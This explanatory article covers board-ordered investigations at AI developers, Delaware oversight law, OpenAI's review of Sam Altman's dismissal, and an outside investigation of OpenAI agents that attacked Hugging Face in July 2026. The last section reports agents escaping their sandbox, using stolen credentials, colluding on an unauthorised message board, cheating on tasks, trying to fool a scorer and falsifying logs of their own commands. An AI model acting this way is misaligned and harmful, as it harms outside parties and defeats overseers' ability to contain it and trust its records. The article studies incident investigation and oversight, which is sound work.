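# Independent investigations at AI developers and the changes to oversight that follow misconduct

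## What an independent investigation is and why a board orders one

An independent investigation is an inquiry into a company's conduct by people who do not report to anyone they are investigating. Banks, manufacturers and universities have long ordered such inquiries after scandals, usually from law firms. Developers of large AI models now order them too. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company then had a law firm review what had happened.

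An investigation may lead to dismissals, an apology, a training course or no action. It may also lead to a structural remedy, which is a lasting change to who makes decisions, who is told about problems or who can object.

Independent investigators may be independent of the executives they question, but they are rarely independent of the company. The board that orders the investigation usually chooses the investigators, pays them, sets their questions and decides who reads their findings.

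### What sets an investigation off

The familiar reason for a board to order an independent investigation is misconduct by people, such as harassing a colleague, punishing a critic or misleading the board. Investigators have to find out who did what and who knew. They can often establish this from interviews and emails.

A safety-reporting failure occurs when a known danger or incident does not reach the people, inside or outside the company, who need to act on it. This kind of failure is harder to spot, and it can happen without anyone lying. For example, an employee might report a worrying test result to a manager who thinks it is someone else's responsibility and does not pass it on. Dismissing the manager would not fix the reporting process, so investigators have to trace how information moves through the company and find where it stopped.

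Another reason for an investigation is harmful conduct by an AI system that exposes weak oversight, as when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. There may be no human suspect at the start, and investigators have to reconstruct what the system did before they can usefully ask why no person stopped it.

In practice these overlap. A harassment case also becomes a case about a reporting failure if it turns out that executives had the same complaint on file two years earlier.

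### Who runs it

The cheapest option is a management inquiry, run by the company's own legal, compliance or audit staff. PwC's *Overseeing internal investigations* (2025), a guide for directors, accepts this for less serious allegations because these staff know the company and save time. When senior management is under suspicion, PwC recommends that the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) or a special committee (a small group of directors to whom the board gives authority over one matter) take charge instead. Dunn (2026), a partner in the advisory firm Province, suggests that directors also consider stepping in when senior employees may have retaliated against someone, or when outside auditors doubt that management is cooperating.

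A board that commissions an inquiry normally puts outside counsel in charge. PwC warns that the company's regular law firm may be the wrong choice because it already has a relationship with management. Under this arrangement, executives no longer see the full scope of the inquiry and cannot manage its spending. PwC and Dunn's firm both sell services to companies under investigation, so readers should be slightly skeptical of their enthusiasm for outside experts. The argument for keeping the inquiry independent of management holds regardless, because people do not investigate their own boss well.

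A technical inquiry by outside researchers is mainly about the AI system. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, carried one out after the Hugging Face attack. Researchers read logs and transcripts, and may run the system again to see whether it repeats the behaviour. They can establish what a model did, but they often lack the authority and training to interview witnesses, which is how investigators find out which executives knew about it and when.

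When a public authority such as a regulator or prosecutor investigates a company, the authority chooses the questions and can use a subpoena to force answers. Dunn reports that American authorities are growing more selective. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices public companies, has taken back its enforcement staff's power to open formal investigations without the full Commission's approval, and Dunn expects fewer cases as a result. That makes the inquiries companies order for themselves more important.

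### From complaint to verification

A complaint can arrive through a hotline, a lawsuit, an internal audit or a regulator's letter. PwC counts 24,980 whistleblower tips to the SEC in the 2024 financial year, up from 12,322 two years earlier. Most complaints don't need the board's involvement. PwC offers five tests of whether directors should oversee one. Three concern accounts, fines and internal controls, another is whether the allegation involves key personnel, and the last is whether someone must act to prevent harm to the public. An AI developer would do well to consider the last test first.

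A board can face a deadline when deciding whether to investigate. Dunn explains that, under a US Department of Justice pilot programme, a company that receives an internal whistleblower's report stays eligible for a presumption against prosecution if it discloses the matter itself within 120 days and cooperates fully. The programme covers designated crimes such as foreign bribery and healthcare fraud, so a warning about a dangerous model would probably fall outside it.

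The next step is the mandate, the written scope of the investigation, which sets out its questions, period, powers and recipients. Dunn advises starting with a plain statement of the allegations, adding closely related matters and revising the mandate as facts emerge. Dunn thinks every enforcement agency will ask, "Where else did this happen?", and a narrow mandate leaves the company exposed to that question. PwC knows of numerous companies that announced their results and then discovered that the problem went further.

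To gather evidence, the company first orders staff to preserve documents. Technicians copy electronic records and log who has handled them. Lawyers then interview witnesses, starting with the people least involved and working towards the suspects. The lawyers should give each witness an Upjohn warning, which explains that they represent the company and not the witness. The warning matters because of legal privilege, which lets a company keep confidential its communications with lawyers made to obtain legal advice. Only the company, not the witness, can waive this privilege.

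Privilege also affects the form of the findings. Some teams write a detailed report, others prepare slides, and others report only orally. PwC cautions that a company may lose privilege over a report if its auditor needs to see it. This gives lawyers some reason to write little down, and a board that received its findings orally has no report to publish.

Then the board has to act on the findings. Dunn thinks that weak action, or none, may be the most damaging failure, worse than a narrow scope or careless handling of privilege. Yet the guidance covers later verification less fully. In PwC's guidance, management reports its progress to the audit committee, but neither PwC nor Dunn calls for an outsider to return after a year to check whether the new rules changed anything. Compliance monitors do this under a settlement or order, and Dunn sees growing scepticism about them at the Department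 of Justice.

### The directors' duty of oversight

A board may order an investigation that could embarrass it partly because it fears liability. Delaware law matters most here, because OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated there.

The duty goes back to *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes. As Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery’s McDonald’s Decision* summarises it, directors must set up a system of reporting and controls and monitor it so that they address red flags. A shareholder can sue because the board had no system or because it ignored the warnings. The directors must have failed in bad faith, knowing that they had a duty to act; carelessness is not enough. The *Caremark* judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law",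 and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) endorsed that description.

A case that the shareholder won, at least for the time being, prompted that comment. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream that carried listeria, and three people died. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) revived a suit against the directors that the lower court had dismissed. The Delaware Supreme Court was unanimous, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker, but according to the allegations listed in Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019), the board had no committee that focused on it. This is close to a safety-reporting failure built into the company, because the directors had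 created no channel for bad news about the product to reach them.

In 2023 the court extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, global head of personnel at McDonald's, had let a culture of sexual harassment grow. His job was to provide a safe and respectful workplace, according to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*. One reason the Delaware Court of Chancery gave in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) was that directors depend on officers for timely information. A head of safety with officer rank at an AI developer would presumably owe the same duty. But the board had responded to the warnings, and the court dismissed all the claims, including the one against Fairhurst, on 1 March, five weeks after its ruling on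 officers, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

The duty also gives the public limited protection. These suits are derivative, meaning a shareholder sues on the company's behalf to recover what the company lost. In *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford*, McCormick (2026), the chancellor who heads the court, states plainly that reducing harm to outsiders is a welcome side effect and not the purpose. A red flag must also warn of a central compliance risk, so the danger that a model might hurt people without its developer breaking any law may not count as one. If so, a statute that requires developers to report incidents also strengthens board oversight, because it turns a danger to the public into a legal risk that directors cannot safely ignore.

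### The eXp World Holdings decision

McCormick's case concerned eXp World Holdings, a real estate company whose self-employed agents earn a share of the revenue from agents they recruit. A pension fund that owns eXp stock sued the directors in October 2024. According to its complaint, two top agents drugged and raped other agents at company events over several years, and the founder and chief executive, Glenn Sanford, profited from the business that both men brought in.

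According to the complaint, an accusation went viral on Facebook in September 2020. The company ended one man's contract but continued to pay him, and kept the other man on. In October, three executives, one of them a director, received an eleven-page memorandum describing at least seven incidents. By April 2022, according to the complaint, another director had received reports from 20 agents. She consulted the company's outside lawyers, who recommended an independent investigation. She passed their advice to her fellow directors and warned them that outsiders would see the internal process as "foxes guarding the hen house".

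The board went ahead with an internal inquiry by five employees, two of them officers. Two people who led it had already helped refuse one complainant's request for a new sponsor. She had asked for the change because the man she accused was earning money from her sales. No policy changed. A board committee declined to renominate the director who had spoken up. The second man stayed until February 2023, when the board suspended him the day after four agents sued in federal court.

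In January 2026 McCormick refused to dismiss the claims against Sanford and the other directors. The defendants had cited the ended contract, the internal inquiry and the suspension as their responses, but she found these so weak that they supported an inference of bad faith. Other boards had done far more. The McDonald's directors acted within a month of the red flags, and their measures included a revised harassment policy, a new hotline, advice from an outside organisation and an end to mandatory arbitration of harassment claims. Directors of the camera maker GoPro recalled a defective product days after videos showed the fault.

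MoFo's *Board Oversight of Internal Investigations*, a law firm's note to directors, cites the case as a reason to consider handing an inquiry to independent directors when allegations involve senior management. That is sensible advice, but the internal inquiry was only one item in a record that also included delay, continued payments and alleged retaliation. McCormick did not hold that a board must follow its lawyers, or that every inquiry led by management breaches the duty. A board that kept an inquiry in house and then acted on the findings might well fare better.

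She also did not find that any of this happened. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge takes the well-pleaded facts in the complaint as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether the plaintiff could win under any "reasonably conceivable" circumstances. Nobody has yet tested the evidence at trial. Because a board normally controls its company's lawsuits, the fund also had to plead specific facts casting doubt on whether at least half the directors could judge the claims impartially, and it did so. The ruling holds as a matter of law that such conduct would breach the directors' duties if the fund can prove it, and the suit continues. The closest thing to a settled fact is the defendants' concession that the board knew of the misconduct by April 2022.

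Even the point of law is in some doubt. In December 2025 another judge of the same court held, in a case about the company Credit Glory, that sexual harassment belongs under employment law and cannot support a claim of this kind. McCormick declined to follow that decision, and added that the active wrongdoing alleged against Sanford was a cover-up and retaliation. She wrote that reasonable trial judges can differ and that it is up to the appeal courts to settle the difference.

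eXp, meanwhile, decided to leave. About six weeks after the ruling Sanford asked shareholders to move the company's legal home to Texas, whose governance environment he called "clearer, more predictable" in a letter that Real Estate News' *eXp looks to Texas after ruling in sex assault case* (2026) quotes. They agreed in May, by roughly 80 million votes to 36.5 million on the preliminary count in Bloomberg Government's *Realty Firm Reeling From ‘Rape Culture’ Case DExiting to Texas* (2026). About half the votes in favour came from people other than insiders, so outside shareholders may have split almost evenly. For future conduct, at least, Delaware's duty of oversight binds only the companies that stay.

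### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

1. Who can start it? The eXp director had 20 reports and a law firm's advice, and still needed the rest of the board. Dunn recommends that the audit committee's charter give it clear authority to hire its own counsel and open an inquiry.

2. What can the investigators see? Emails and witnesses may be enough for a harassment case. An inquiry into an AI system also needs logs, test results and often the model itself, and a mandate modelled on an ordinary misconduct case could easily omit them.

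3. Who can overrule them? Look for whoever can narrow the scope, cut the budget or stop the work early. If that person is an executive under suspicion, "independent" is the wrong word.

4. What does the company publish? It may release the full report, a summary in its own words, or a sentence announcing that the matter is closed. Nobody outside can check a summary against a report that the company keeps to itself.

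5. Who checks afterwards? If the answer is management, the people who let the problem grow will certify that they have fixed it. A shareholder suit is a slow substitute. McCormick ruled more than five years after the first public accusation at eXp, and decided only that the case could continue.

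## The law firm's review of Sam Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's review of Sam Altman's dismissal is probably the best-known independent investigation at an AI developer. WilmerHale, a large American law firm, spent three months on it and examined more than 30,000 documents. The public got a press release of about 800 words, and much of the argument since then has been about what it means.

### From the dismissal to the inquiry

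On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's six-member board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board he chaired, and he quit. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that Brockman had not known what the other directors were planning. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, backed Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back.

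On 21 November the company decided to rehire both men. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had changed sides during the crisis. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a software executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

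The departing directors had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. They had the strongest reason to want a searching inquiry, but they left it to their successors, Taylor and Summers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported on 8 December that Taylor and Summers had interviewed "several leading law firms" and chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin.

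Farrow says that Altman helped install Taylor and Summers. If so, Altman helped choose the people who would judge him. This is a real weakness, though perhaps unavoidable. The new board came out of a negotiation, and because most of the staff backed Altman, the old directors could hardly have imposed someone he rejected.

The order of events seems to me a more serious problem, and nobody needs inside sources to see it.

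OpenAI had rehired Altman 17 days before it retained WilmerHale. An adverse finding would have forced Taylor and Summers to reopen the agreement that ended the crisis, and perhaps to face another staff revolt. They may have been willing to do that, but they were reviewing a decision that had already been made, and it is easier to approve such a decision than to make it.

Outsiders expected the inquiry to repair reputations as well as find facts. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, predicted that the investigation would help the new board make credible decisions. Simon Gaugush, a partner at the law firm Carlton Fields, said that such investigations can rebuild employees' and investors' trust. WilmerHale's own reputation had suffered after it coached two university presidents for a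 disastrous appearance before Congress.

### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and had briefed the special committee several times. The committee described the assignment as a review of the events concerning the removals of 17 November, and said the lawyers had also evaluated management and governance issues, some already raised with the old board and others they identified themselves. The committee did not name these issues, so it is unclear how closely the lawyers examined Altman's earlier conduct.

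The committee reported these findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman "precipitated the events of November 17".
- The old board's public statement that day accurately recounted its decision and its reasons.
- The old board believed that its actions would ease internal management problems, and did not expect them to destabilise the company.
- The decision did not arise from worries about whether products were safe or secure, how fast development was moving, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.
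- The old board acted on a shortened timetable, without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to address its concerns.
- The old board acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

In the same announcement, Taylor said, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." This was the new board's opinion, formed after it heard from the committee, and WilmerHale's published findings do not include that conclusion.

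Readers almost immediately confused the law firm's findings with the "right leaders" conclusion. The Verge's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI’s board after investigation into sudden firing* attributed that conclusion to the law firm's work. A commentary titled *OpenAI the board expands* described the investigation as "finding no wrongdoing anywhere". However, the published findings include criticism of the old board's haste but no judgement on whether Altman did anything wrong.

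### What the wording leaves open

A board can usually dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, but very little short of a court order or a legal prohibition would compel it to. The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal would therefore be true of nearly every chief executive. It is equally compatible with Altman having misled the directors repeatedly and with his having merely exasperated them.

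WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement accurately recounted the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman. They acted because they believed he had not been candid, but the finding did not establish whether that belief was correct, which was what most people wanted to know. On the day the summary was released, Gerut pointed out that it did not explain where the loss of trust came from or how it led to a dismissal.

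The finding about safety has caused even more confusion. It concerns the old board's motives, and honesty and safety are hard to separate at a company like OpenAI. If a chief executive gave directors false information about a model's safety testing, they might dismiss him because they could no longer trust him. A lawyer could accurately record the reason as a loss of trust, even though the dismissal also had to do with safety.

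This may be close to what happened. The old directors alleged, among other things, that Altman had deceived them about safety protocols, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation of him by Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*. That claim and WilmerHale's finding could both be true.

Taylor and Summers later defended the review in print and claimed more than the summary had. They wrote that the review's findings rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman, and quoted the sentence about the old board's motives in support. But a finding about why directors acted cannot show that they lacked other good reasons to act. This argument also does not address Toner's complaint that Altman had not been honest with the board.

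They argued more convincingly that the review was fair, writing that Toner and McCauley had both given the lawyers ample input and that the committee had considered it carefully. Toner and McCauley did not deny having been heard. In a joint statement when the summary came out, they said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. The public never learned how the lawyers assessed that accusation.

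Perhaps the strongest evidence in the new board's favour is that D'Angelo, who had helped to dismiss Altman and knew the case against him from the inside, still joined the unanimous vote of confidence. His vote isn't conclusive, because a director could believe the original accusations and also think that a second dismissal would wreck the company.

### Four changes to governance

OpenAI announced four governance measures alongside the findings:

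1. a new set of corporate governance guidelines;
2. a stronger conflict-of-interest policy;
3. an anonymous whistleblower hotline for all employees and contractors;
4. additional board committees, including one on mission and strategy.

The board also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Altman also regained his seat on the board. *OpenAI the board expands* notes that none of the three new directors had known views on AI safety, but also that none had known strong ties to Altman.

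The hotline and the committees are structural remedies, at least formally. A later safety committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). The conflict-of-interest policy is harder to judge because, as The Verge noted, OpenAI did not elaborate on it despite wide reporting of concerns about Altman's outside investments.

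None of the four measures obviously addresses the central finding. If directors could not trust what their chief executive told them, they needed some way to check it. The hotline might help, but only if an employee knows that the board has heard something false, and most employees do not know what the board hears. A more direct remedy would have been for the heads of safety and legal affairs to report regularly to the directors without Altman present. The board may have arranged something similar under its new guidelines, but the announcement does not mention it.

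### The missing report

Farrow and Marantz's investigation, published in April 2026, drew on internal memos that they called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They also reported that WilmerHale had produced no written report.

Farrow told The Verge that the firm had delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He said that many legal experts he consulted found this extraordinary and that it shocked many people at the company. He compared it with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which collapsed in accounting scandals in the early 2000s. Those investigations led to hundreds of published pages, which shows that the firm produces written reports when clients want them. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, however, because it was a private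 company and still in business, whereas Enron and WorldCom had public shareholders who had lost fortunes.

Accounts differ on who received the briefings. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides the two directors who oversaw the review had received one, and Altman replied that he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thinks Altman's answer was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed. Farrow also says some directors believe they should have been briefed.

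Farrow described another disagreement over OpenAI's records. One director apparently wanted to vote against the company's conversion to a for-profit business, but a lawyer in the meeting warned that a vote against it could attract too much scrutiny. The vote was recorded as an abstention. OpenAI disputes the account.

Much of this rests on unnamed sources, and readers can check neither Farrow's evidence nor WilmerHale's. But a written report with a list of recipients would have quickly settled the argument about the briefings.

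### Privilege, and why lawyers report aloud

The usual explanation for an oral report is legal privilege. The leading American case on this privilege is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug maker, had learned that a foreign subsidiary had made questionable payments to government officials. Its general counsel sent questionnaires to managers and interviewed employees. The tax authorities demanded the results.

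The Supreme Court sided with the company and rejected a lower court's rule that limited the privilege to the senior people who control a company's decisions. It reasoned that junior employees often have the facts a lawyer needs to give good advice, so what they tell the company's lawyers for that purpose can be privileged too.

The privilege covers the communication but leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. If an OpenAI executive told WilmerHale that Altman had lied to her, a court would probably not order the firm to hand over its notes of the conversation. But the court could still require her to testify under oath about whether he had lied.

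A company normally waives privilege over a report by giving it to an outsider, sometimes without meaning to. In most American federal courts, a company that shows a privileged report to a regulator cannot then withhold it from private litigants, and the waiver may extend to other communications on the same subject. A company also risks waiver if it relies on its lawyers' conclusions in court but refuses to reveal how they reached them. This risk gives it a reason to publish conclusions sparingly and leave out the evidence.

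OpenAI had good reason to worry about litigation. In early 2024 the SEC was reportedly examining whether the company had misled investors and reviewing Altman's internal communications. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, sued later that year. Both would have wanted a detailed account of Altman's alleged dishonesty written by OpenAI's own lawyers.

Other arguments for reporting orally are more sympathetic. Witnesses may speak more freely if they do not expect their words to appear in a document. A written report can also damage someone's reputation by repeating an allegation that the lawyers could not confirm. And directors can question the lawyers in a briefing, and may learn more that way than from a cautious memorandum.

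However, a written report from counsel to the board is also privileged, provided that the company keeps it confidential. An oral report further protects the company against a leak, an auditor's request or an unfavourable ruling. But OpenAI could have kept one written copy with its lawyers and let each new director read it. It could also have published a factual account and withheld the legal advice; General Motors and Uber both published material from outside lawyers' inquiries. Given those options, the case for having no written report looks weak, at least for a company whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.

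### Who bears the cost

Many employees cooperated with WilmerHale, but they have no way of knowing whether the lawyers believed them, disbelieved them or decided that their complaints fell outside the review. They could see that Altman was back on the board and that three of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. An employee deciding whether to use the new hotline would reasonably take that into account.

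A regulator can interview the same witnesses, but it has to start again with older memories and without what the investigators learned about who knew what. Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, investors could demand the documentation behind the review under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which allows shareholders to inspect certain company records. That right would not give them access to anything that was only said aloud.

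Later boards may lose the most. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Bloomberg Law's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025). His departure was unrelated to the review, but it removed one of the two directors who had overseen it. If someone makes a new complaint about Altman, the board will need to know whether it resembles the old ones and may have to rely on Taylor's memory and whatever notes the lawyers kept.

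This matters more when a case rests on many small details. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that he and Farrow had found no single smoking gun, only an accumulation of small, detailed patterns of behaviour. Someone listening to a briefing can remember one dramatic lie much more easily than dozens of minor inconsistencies, which each have an innocent explanation and whose force depends on seeing them side by side.

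The lack of a detailed public account of the review has also hurt Altman. He told Farrow and Marantz that the complaints stem from a tendency to please people and avoid conflict, which he says he has at least partly overcome. They also spent months looking into damaging rumours about his private life, some of them spread by rivals, and found nothing to support them. When such rumours are circulating, an innocent person would benefit from a public record of what investigators had examined and rejected.

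### Testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Some of the evidence still became public through Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Brockman, Sutskever and Taylor were among the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who briefly replaced Altman in November 2023, gave the testimony most directly relevant to the review. Dupré reports that in a recorded deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviews models for safety before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no".

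Murati's account is a senior executive's allegation, made under oath, of dishonesty about a safety check. It should trouble anyone who took the March 2024 summary to mean that there were no safety problems. However, it does not contradict WilmerHale's finding on safety, which concerned the old board's motives, or establish that the directors knew about the conversation. The public does not know whether WilmerHale examined the episode or, if it did, what it concluded.

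Jurors also heard passages from a 52-page memo in which Sutskever told the old board that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Mint's opinion column *Altman versus Musk*. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo counted five witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty. When Molo asked Altman whether he was honest, Altman answered "I believe so", then changed his answer to "yes", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

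The trial also reflected badly on the old board. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, describes testimony that the board had followed bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman. Experts thought poor governance was the more likely explanation. Either explanation would fit WilmerHale's criticism that the directors acted hastily and without a full inquiry.

A trial is a poor replacement for an investigation. Musk runs a rival AI company, and his lawyers selected evidence to damage Altman, not to give a balanced history of OpenAI. After about two hours, the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims, so the court did not have to decide who was telling the truth. The public now has sworn accusations from the trial and the review's conclusions, but no published finding on whether Altman misled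 his board.

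## How outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They took control of some of its servers and copied four private code repositories. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network.

WilmerHale relied mainly on interviews and old documents to work out what a handful of people had said to one another. The researchers who investigated this attack had transcripts, which record the commands an agent ran alongside the reasoning it wrote as it worked, called its chain of thought. They could read this reasoning without depending on a witness's cooperation. But there were over a thousand relevant transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and some agents had tampered with the record.

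In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI says it also worked with outside lawyers and experts who assisted them, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often hire experts through their lawyers so that legal privilege may cover the experts' work. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked under an agreement that let them publish within limits.

### What OpenAI asked them to find out

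OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. A week later METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones to find the "motives" behind the behaviour and how they arose. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. On 29 July METR reached an agreement with OpenAI, which had asked for the analysis, and work began that evening.

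Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They took no fee, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models, which they used to analyse the material.

The mandate had seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's own proposal: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, had contributed to the misbehaviour.

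Three more questions from the proposal were out of scope: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told the team that a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Those dates are defensible for a study of that attack, but they left out the agents' unauthorised message boards during training, which went back to May, and the further compromise of OpenAI's own network up to 19 July.

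### Six days on site

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. When the team asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million board entries, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their 1 August draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

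The outside researchers then asked OpenAI to choose between supplying much broader data, so that they could check whether they had seen everything, and letting them go ahead with what they had and describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second, quicker option but invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

On this visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the team's transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity, which meant the investigators had been studying the attack without most of the evidence.

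The problem was that OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, it ran a broader search for agents that had used the main message board and found 1,196 transcripts. This gave the team about 1,300 in all, which it estimated contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra time also allowed the team to correct some basic misunderstandings. Until the third visit, they thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project, when it was actually part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have unknowingly based their report on less than a third of the evidence.

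The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data from the company but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked access to the model, even for its own researchers. The investigators therefore could not put the model back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaved differently.

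### An implicated model as research assistant

Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents search and summarise them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

Sol made some ordinary mistakes, such as when one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. More subtly, Sol often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team had another analysis agent review the case, that agent suggested that the original summary might have overstated the concern,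 partly because other agents had approved the change.

The investigators never caught Sol lying, but METR concedes that they might not have noticed if it had. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that the method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. That objection seems right. Having another company's model repeat part of the analysis would have been an obvious safeguard, and other readers asked whether OpenAI had allowed it. In the team's defence, nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

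### What the transcripts showed

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how they would be checked for cheating. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks usually looked for a way to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no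 such check, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

The transcripts also gave better evidence of intent than investigators of human misconduct usually get. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Of 533 agents already established on the board, more than 90% quickly took part. LessWrong readers picked out one that refused, having described the activity as malicious and concluded that it should stay away.

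The team found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own commands. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, aimed at deceiving the scorer. They found few attempts to deceive people. That finding is reassuring, but it is one of the weaker ones, because Sol did most of the searching and a successful deception would be hard to find.

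### Where OpenAI's account differs

METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had drawn on the outside researchers' work, but they had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to confirm it.

The two accounts mostly agree. In both, the unreleased research model drove the attack, impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and the message board helped the cheating spread. OpenAI adds that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

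OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and that many already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. The remedy depends on the motive, because hiding the answers better would stop agents from stealing them but would do little about agents that try to deceive whoever assesses them.

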